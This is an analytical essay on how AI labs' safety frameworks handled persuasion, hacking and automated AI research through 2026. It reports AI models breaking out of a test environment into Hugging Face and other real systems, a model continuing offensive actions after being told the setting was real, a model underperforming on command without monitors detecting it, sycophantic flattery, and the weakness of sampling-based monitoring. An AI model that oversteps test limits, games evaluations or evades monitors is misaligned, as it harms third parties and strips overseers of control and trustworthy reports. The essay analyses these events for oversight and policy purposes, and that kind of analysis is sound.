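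*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of Brookings said it ignored people at particular risk, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

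The timing is consistent with Bogen's worry but doesn't show that rising scores caused the decision. OpenAI's point about society is stronger for ordinary propaganda than for the extreme persuasion its old framework described. A government can require labels on AI-made videos, but labels would not help much against a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

### The five criteria

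OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The first two columns below summarize its rules, and the third is an assessment of how well persuasion meets them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Arguable: propaganda could provoke mass violence, but through many steps |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: tests can measure changes of opinion |
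| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI says it does not fit |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that attacker | Probably: one person could run millions of tailored conversations |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Disputed |

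thezvi thinks the last criterion is the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out, and argues that it fails for very persuasive models. People can't easily reverse a harm if the model has persuaded them not to try. OpenAI's own explanation refers to severity instead. It did not say which of the other criteria persuasion met, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would bring it back.

The "measurable" criterion can lead a lab to do less about a risk because it is poorly understood. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research categories, despite the severe potential harm, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also cited physical obstacles such as obtaining nuclear material.

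Yet the criterion still allows some abilities that are hard to measure. A model crosses OpenAI's first threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. METR's trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, so judging whether a model helps as much as an extra engineer may be at least as hard as judging whether it can persuade people.

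A company can instead respond to poor measurements with more caution. Anthropic treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can make a positive case that the model is far enough below it. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, that it has sometimes treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. But this caution protects people only from capabilities already on the list, and OpenAI applies its "measurable" criterion earlier, when it decides what to put there.

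Such caution would be burdensome for an ability as vague as persuasion, since a company might never be able to rule out a dangerous level. That is a reasonable argument against setting a firm threshold right away, but a poor one for leaving persuasion out of the research categories, which OpenAI created partly for abilities that need better tests. Anthropic did not list persuasion in 2024 either, saying it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

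### What persuasion experiments can measure

Three months after OpenAI's decision, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three large experiments on persuasion. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

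| Model | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points |

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. About 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions often mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power makes a model 1.6 points more persuasive. A hundred times as much would add 3.2 points, less than the 3.5-point gap they measured directly between the two versions of GPT-4o. They also trained a second model to choose each reply from at least 12 options by predicting which would change the participant's opinion most. This raised a small open model that can run on a laptop from about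 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked much better, making them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These results weaken the case that persuasion is too hard to measure, but they don't show that it could cause severe harm. Participants were paid, focused for several minutes and reported opinions instead of casting votes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adds that earlier studies often lacked direct comparisons with real campaign advertisements. Without such comparisons, it is hard to know how worrying a ten-point change is. The results also suggest that OpenAI's monitoring can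 cover only part of the problem, since an attacker can train a small open model instead of using OpenAI's products.

Google DeepMind tested what people did as well as what they believed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one choice. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and put money behind their choice.

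The model could change both beliefs and behavior, but results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so a company that counted only suspicious phrases in a model's answers could misjudge the danger.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to participants in order to measure it. Weapons researchers face the same limit, but they can test laboratory skills close to the final step. The gap between a safe experiment and mass harm is much wider for manipulation.

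Persuasion tests are also slow, because someone has to recruit and debrief thousands of people. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasizes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. In practice, a rule that favors measurable risks may favor the ones a program can score, much as early AI researchers favored chess and Atari games.

### A harm that was on nobody's list

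OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, or sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas and agreed with users when it should have challenged them. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

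OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, including greater reliance on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the positive results.

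Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have prevented this. A persuasion test measures whether a model can change someone's mind, while a sycophantic model tells people they are already right. Sycophancy is also a propensity, and OpenAI's thresholds were for capabilities. It was not especially hard to measure, though. Akbulut and colleagues mention DarkBench, a benchmark that includes sycophancy along with other manipulative behaviors.

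OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which partly supports its view that it can deal with such harms outside a framework for catastrophes. But by then the update had already changed a product with hundreds of millions of users. The quick withdrawal also depended on the fault being obvious, and a model that flattered people more subtly might have gone on doing so for months.

### Manipulation returns

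In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The studies by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of this work, and Google used the same methods to assess Gemini 3 Pro before publishing the methods in full.

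Google calls the threshold exploratory. Like OpenAI, it expects society to be able to defend itself, and it also expects the harm to develop relatively slowly. Google still kept manipulation on its list, which OpenAI did not, but recommends less demanding security for it than for automated AI research. This seems the better response to an uncertain risk, because the company continues to collect evidence before release. However, the threshold covers only misuse, so it would not have caught an accident like the sycophantic update, in which nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

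Regulation brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (treated as one risk), loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets that code and California's law on frontier AI. The document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

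Regulators have made OpenAI address manipulation by including it in a legal list of risks, but OpenAI has not yet said how much manipulation would be too much. Its new document divides each of the other three risks into three tiers, with examples of what a model in each tier could do, but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks and is still developing a way to assess this one. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

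Autonomy also returned, mostly as a concern about loss of control. OpenAI's highest tier for this risk covers models that can acquire resources and expand despite active countermeasures, which is close to the earlier idea of ARA. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for replication, but it covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Such a model could do damage without leaving the company, so it would not need to survive on rented servers like the systems feared in 2023.

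In April 2026, Google introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below its existing thresholds and are meant to catch risks of significant but not severe harm sooner. So far, one level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from its own internal use of the model.

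*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment from the research group GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but finds both levels vague. Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would show that it can't rule out a loss of control. Google also set no lower level for manipulation, although that risk is perhaps most likely to appear as many fairly small harms.

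The table shows where each body had placed these abilities in the versions discussed here.

| Body and document | Autonomy and self-replication | AI research | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Threshold for systems capable of sabotage; none for replication alone | Threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Research categories | Tracked category | Outside the framework; usage rules and monitoring |
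| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Three tiers under loss of control, largely exploratory | Self-improvement, under loss of control | Listed, without capability tiers |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness | Two thresholds | One exploratory threshold |
| European Union, code of practice | Loss of control, always assessed | Not one of the four listed risks | Harmful manipulation, always assessed |

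## In 2026, hacking ability exposed gaps in the lab frameworks

OpenAI has tracked hacking since its first framework in 2023, while Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for it. By 2026 both companies had models that could break into well-protected systems with little human help. Both had noticed the growing ability and held models back because of it, but they were less prepared for what the models did during tests. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

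### From puzzles to simulated networks

Hacking is easier to score than persuasion. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organizers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate security flaw, and anyone who produces the text has solved the challenge. Cybench, the benchmark in Murray and colleagues' risk pilot, consists of such challenges, so a program can score it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach "High", the lower of its two thresholds for hacking.

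A good puzzle score doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack. Every puzzle has a planted flaw to find, and the work ends when the model has the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in a row.

AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes AISI's results from April. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

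AISI counted the steps each model completed, which made the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview look less abrupt. The average number of steps rose by about 40%. If AISI had counted only completed attacks, the score would have risen from zero to 30%.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second range (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

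| AISI report | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three successes to six means little by itself, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

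Mythos Preview was a real jump in hacking ability, but anyone following tests of earlier models could have seen it coming. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) points out that models had shown sophisticated hacking ability throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement in February 2026.

### Anthropic had no threshold for hacking

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and the company had revised it four times by July 8. It has four thresholds. The first covers AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research in fields where fast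 progress could threaten international security, though for now Anthropic measures this only in AI research.

Anthropic's policy probably leaves out hacking because of how it defines a catastrophe. It covers only the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm, so a very costly wave of computer crime could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough but still finds the exclusion odd, because a company has to deal with hacking in practice.

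Anthropic did deal with hacking ability in practice. It began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely inside the company on February 24, after a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, the first time it had required one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests on two benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, and on the Firefox browser. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally and would instead give access to selected organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, in a program called Project Glasswing.

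Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less confident about automated AI R&D than it had been with any earlier model.

Anthropic therefore noticed the hacking ability and acted on it even though hacking wasn't on its list. In this case the company did more than its policy required. But the omission left outsiders without a published standard for when Anthropic would restrict a model because of its hacking ability, or for what would make it safe to lift the restriction.

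Anthropic later found a way to release a similar model, Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but more of the software that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. When this software detects hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as writing exploits. This seems a sensible compromise, but the underlying model can still hack, so public safety depends on the screening software.

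Zvi takes the companies' policies "seriously" but not "literally". He expects the companies to act on an obvious danger even when a model has technically crossed no threshold. Mythos Preview fits that description. He also expects companies to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Outsiders who rely on a company's judgment have to accept both kinds of exception, and the second is harder to tell apart from a company excusing itself.

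### Hacking in the August risk report

Since version 3 of its policy, Anthropic has published a risk report every few months that weighs its models' abilities and behavior against its safeguards. The second appeared on August 14, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The 186-page report has no chapter on hacking and no rating for it.

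ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading, nevertheless identifies hacking as the largest cause of change in the document. It appears in the sections on monitoring, on incidents and on protecting models from theft. Anthropic also uses it to judge distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. To count as a success, such an attack must collect roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and make the other model better at high-risk tasks, which Anthropic defines as coding, hacking and biology. Hacking is also one reason the company wants to keep customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, since a campaign can look harmless one request at a time.

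The most important change concerned misalignment, the risk that a model acts in ways its developers and a reasonable person would not accept. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is attributes the increase mainly to a late-July AISI test in which the testers had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access.

AISI reports that agents went beyond the limits of that test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run, so about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs apparently included such an action. AISI cautions that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so that rate is a poor guide to how often such actions would happen again. Some of the actions affected real people and organizations.

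Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report. According to Zvi, the company attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty", which is compatible with ai.rud.is's explanation. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

The report's risk model explains why hacking was covered under misalignment. To estimate the danger from each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs by the expected harm if it does, and by the share of that harm its safeguards fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers. They include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company, but not breaking into an unrelated company's website.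 Such a break-in counts mainly as evidence about how a model behaves, which affects the estimated probability of misalignment, even if it does too little damage to affect the estimate of expected harm.

The incidents also weakened some of Anthropic's arguments. Its central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade the company's oversight. If that is true, seeing no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. But after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic discovered that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Zvi notes that the company found these incidents only in a review prompted by the events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would notice something worse.

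That objection is strong, because a model doesn't need to hide if nobody checks what it does. ai.rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors examined 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models used tools. If the monitor chose exchanges at random, an agent would have about a 50% chance of completing 350 of them without any being examined.

A threshold for hacking would probably not have helped here, because it would have shown that Anthropic's models were good at hacking, which the company already knew. Anthropic had overlooked what the models did with that ability during tests.

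### A safeguard that depended on an untracked ability

OpenAI's experience shows that a threshold can leave a gap too. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first to reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. Outside experts accused OpenAI of failing to add safeguards that its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). These safeguards are for models that a company uses heavily in its own research, and are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do.

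OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, because a model that can find a security flaw but soon loses track of a plan is less likely to carry out an attack on its own. But OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to a research category in 2025, so its framework had no threshold for deciding whether a model had enough of it. A required safeguard therefore depended on an ability that OpenAI had chosen not to track in full, and OpenAI alone judged whether the condition applied. METR's time horizons could not have settled the argument either, because nobody had agreed on what length would count as enough.

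Critics had anticipated some of these gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, praised the framework for addressing misalignment in models that OpenAI uses internally, but expressed moderate concern about its thresholds, especially for hacking. The response also objected that OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

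The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that raised the complaint in February, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI's list included long-range autonomy, which affected what outsiders noticed because they could compare the company's conduct with a published rule. The listing had less effect on what OpenAI did, because the rule didn't say how to measure one of its conditions.

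### Astra reaches the critical level

The July break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

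Johnson and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the models in the break-in seemed to meet the definition. Johnson acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws the models used might not have been the most severe. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and continued to rate GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The other model was unreleased and more capable, so Sol's rating does not show whether it was Critical.

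On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

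OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than Sol. While attempting these, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

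This evidence is strong, but it covers fewer targets than the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" implies. OpenAI cautiously inferred that Astra could do the same against other targets. Because the phrase is vague, OpenAI had earlier been able to leave the July models' status undecided. ExploitBench alone could not have determined Astra's rating, because a perfect score shows only that the test is too easy.

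OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for that level. OpenAI paused some training in August, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. The dates make it less certain than it appears that the threshold caused the pause.

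OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for the slowdown. In its account of September 1, OpenAI connects the two-week pause to the break-in, after which it wanted to isolate its training systems better and strengthen its monitoring. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The extra monitoring of Astra does follow directly from the threshold, because OpenAI added it after deciding that the model might be Critical.

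Anthropic had no threshold but took similar action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company stopped its internal hacking evaluations while it improved security. It also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking in the safety framework | No threshold | Tracked since 2023 |
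| Reason for holding back a model | A decision outside the policy | Possible Critical ability |
| Release | Mythos Preview for selected partners only; Fable 5 for general use, with a weaker model handling cyber requests | GPT-6 Astra for general use, with advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group |
| Training | Riskier environments paused for several weeks | Some training paused for two weeks; the largest run on hold until August 28 |

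Two companies are too few to show what effect a threshold has, especially when both were reacting to similar incidents. But the comparison suggests that a visible break-in can prompt a company to act at least as much as a threshold in its framework can. OpenAI's threshold mainly gave the public an earlier and more specific warning, because the company had to explain which level Astra might have reached and what it would do before release.

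OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement and two days after confirming the rating. It judged that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate screening software and account monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

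### What models do while companies test them

The first safety frameworks mostly dealt with what a model could do and what would happen after its release. Dangerous-capability evaluations were supposed to establish both before anyone could be hurt. But a good test of hacking makes the model more dangerous than usual, because testers turn off safeguards and provide tools to draw out the most it can do.

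In its analysis of the break-in, OpenAI said it believes the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. The test had weaker protections than the public product. OpenAI's internal monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover all the training runs and other uses in which models had tools.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had already argued in April, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that misuse was too narrow a way to think about hacking. They urged policymakers to treat the model as a loss-of-control issue too. By September, OpenAI said it had to prevent both criminal use of Astra and harmful actions that Astra might take without being asked, including during development.

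The second danger depends on propensity, or what a model tends to do, which a hacking score can't measure. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face while taking an evaluation. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation and added honeypots, tempting targets that a model should leave alone, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never tried to, although it was better at hacking.

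This is encouraging but limited evidence. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or 30 attempts among 1,000 agents. OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect security limits and designed this test after learning what had gone wrong, so Astra might still break those limits in a different kind of situation.

A model's own account of its actions can also mislead testers. During its most serious incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic judged that the evidence available to the model clearly showed otherwise. When the company edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the setting was real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions, so confusion about the setting does not fully explain its behavior.

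Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being detected by the monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Most of that drop may be real, but some of it could be due to monitors missing more misbehavior.

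OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would change its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to combine monitoring, security and work on models' behavior. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework still dated from 2023, when Critical models were hypothetical. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 rules, which include long-range autonomy as a research category, remain its latest public ones.

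## In 2026, AI research was tracked by the pace of progress

Testers could still make hacking tests harder in 2026 by giving models better-protected targets. They had more trouble measuring AI research ability, because the best models were already doing very well on the tasks meant to test it. Anthropic came to judge this ability largely by how fast its models were improving and how much of that speed was due to AI. In November, OpenAI proposed tracking how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which requires no research tasks.

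### Anthropic's task tests saturate

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already saturated by the time of its first risk report in February 2026, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A saturated test can't show that a model is safely below a threshold. Anthropic instead argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and it had surveyed staff about this. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, because one respondent had never directly given the answer the company reported.

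In April, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos Preview that the model had saturated many of the company's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". That left Anthropic with two weaker kinds of evidence. It could look for acceleration in its models' results over time, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", or ask employees what the model was good and bad at, which it called "inherently subjective".

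By the August risk report, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It was less confident in that judgment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. It still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", though with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is.

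### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic's 2024 R&D threshold had two conditions: automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split them into separate levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, has a single threshold that a model can reach in two ways.

One way is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

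In the policy's example of this doubling, developers normally triple their computing power each year and improve their algorithms enough to get three times as much out of it, a 9-fold increase in effective scale. At twice the speed, they make two years of progress in one, so the increase becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace of progress, since they might, for instance, spend the time they save waiting for computers to run their experiments.

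Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, compared the actual pace of progress only with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, from July, also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic had seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. AI that only keeps progress from slowing down therefore doesn't meet the new requirement.

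Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the pace, because a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains. This satisfies the April comparison but not the July version, which would require an 81-fold increase in a year. Anthropic reasons that the pace may stay constant instead of accelerating if other factors slow progress about as much as AI speeds it up.

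This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. It also adds a comparison with something Anthropic can observe, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. But in the example, AI produces half of all progress, and the public would presumably want to know that even if the pace looked normal. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and says it might make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

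Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report whose public version left out important information. It would not automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If competitors have such models, it promises to match their safety measures only when it has strong evidence that all of them can make that case.

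### AI research as a stand-in for other fields

The threshold also covers other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now. It says it chose AI research because the work probably suits current models and is "more tractable to assess" than work in other fields. In the February report, which METR quotes, Anthropic called AI research its "early proxy" for the wider ability.

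Anthropic has good reason to make this choice. It employs AI researchers, has records of their work and can see whether models are replacing them, but it can't observe a weapons laboratory as closely. Faster AI research could also bring every other danger on its list sooner, so the company would need to track it even if other fields were just as easy to measure.

But Anthropic is also measuring what is convenient. It infers that if models can't automate AI research, they can't automate research in other fields either, which holds only if AI research is automated first. It may not be, since AI has had success with famous open problems in mathematics, while in August Anthropic still did not think AI had doubled the speed of its own research.

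Mathematics suits models because a computer can check a proof. Energy and robotics will probably take longer, since much of the work needs physical experiments. Progress in AI research is most likely to fail as an early warning for dangerous fields where researchers can test many designs quickly in simulation. Anthropic's policy does not require the company to test those fields separately.

### Progress can double without automation

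Anthropic tracks the overall pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It found that Mythos Preview had improved more than expected from the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and therefore concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The index cannot measure what caused the gain, so this conclusion rested on Anthropic's judgment.

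The same kind of acceleration had happened before. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. AI agents were still poor at research in 2024, so they can't have caused much of the acceleration.

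In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

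That may not meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, though it sounds as if it does. Suppose AI caused 60% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.4 times as fast as before, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of only 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.43. If progress had instead tripled, the upper end of METR's interval, AI would have to account for 75% of the increase to double the pace. Whether the threshold has been met therefore depends heavily on AI's share of the increase, which nobody can measure directly.

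Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

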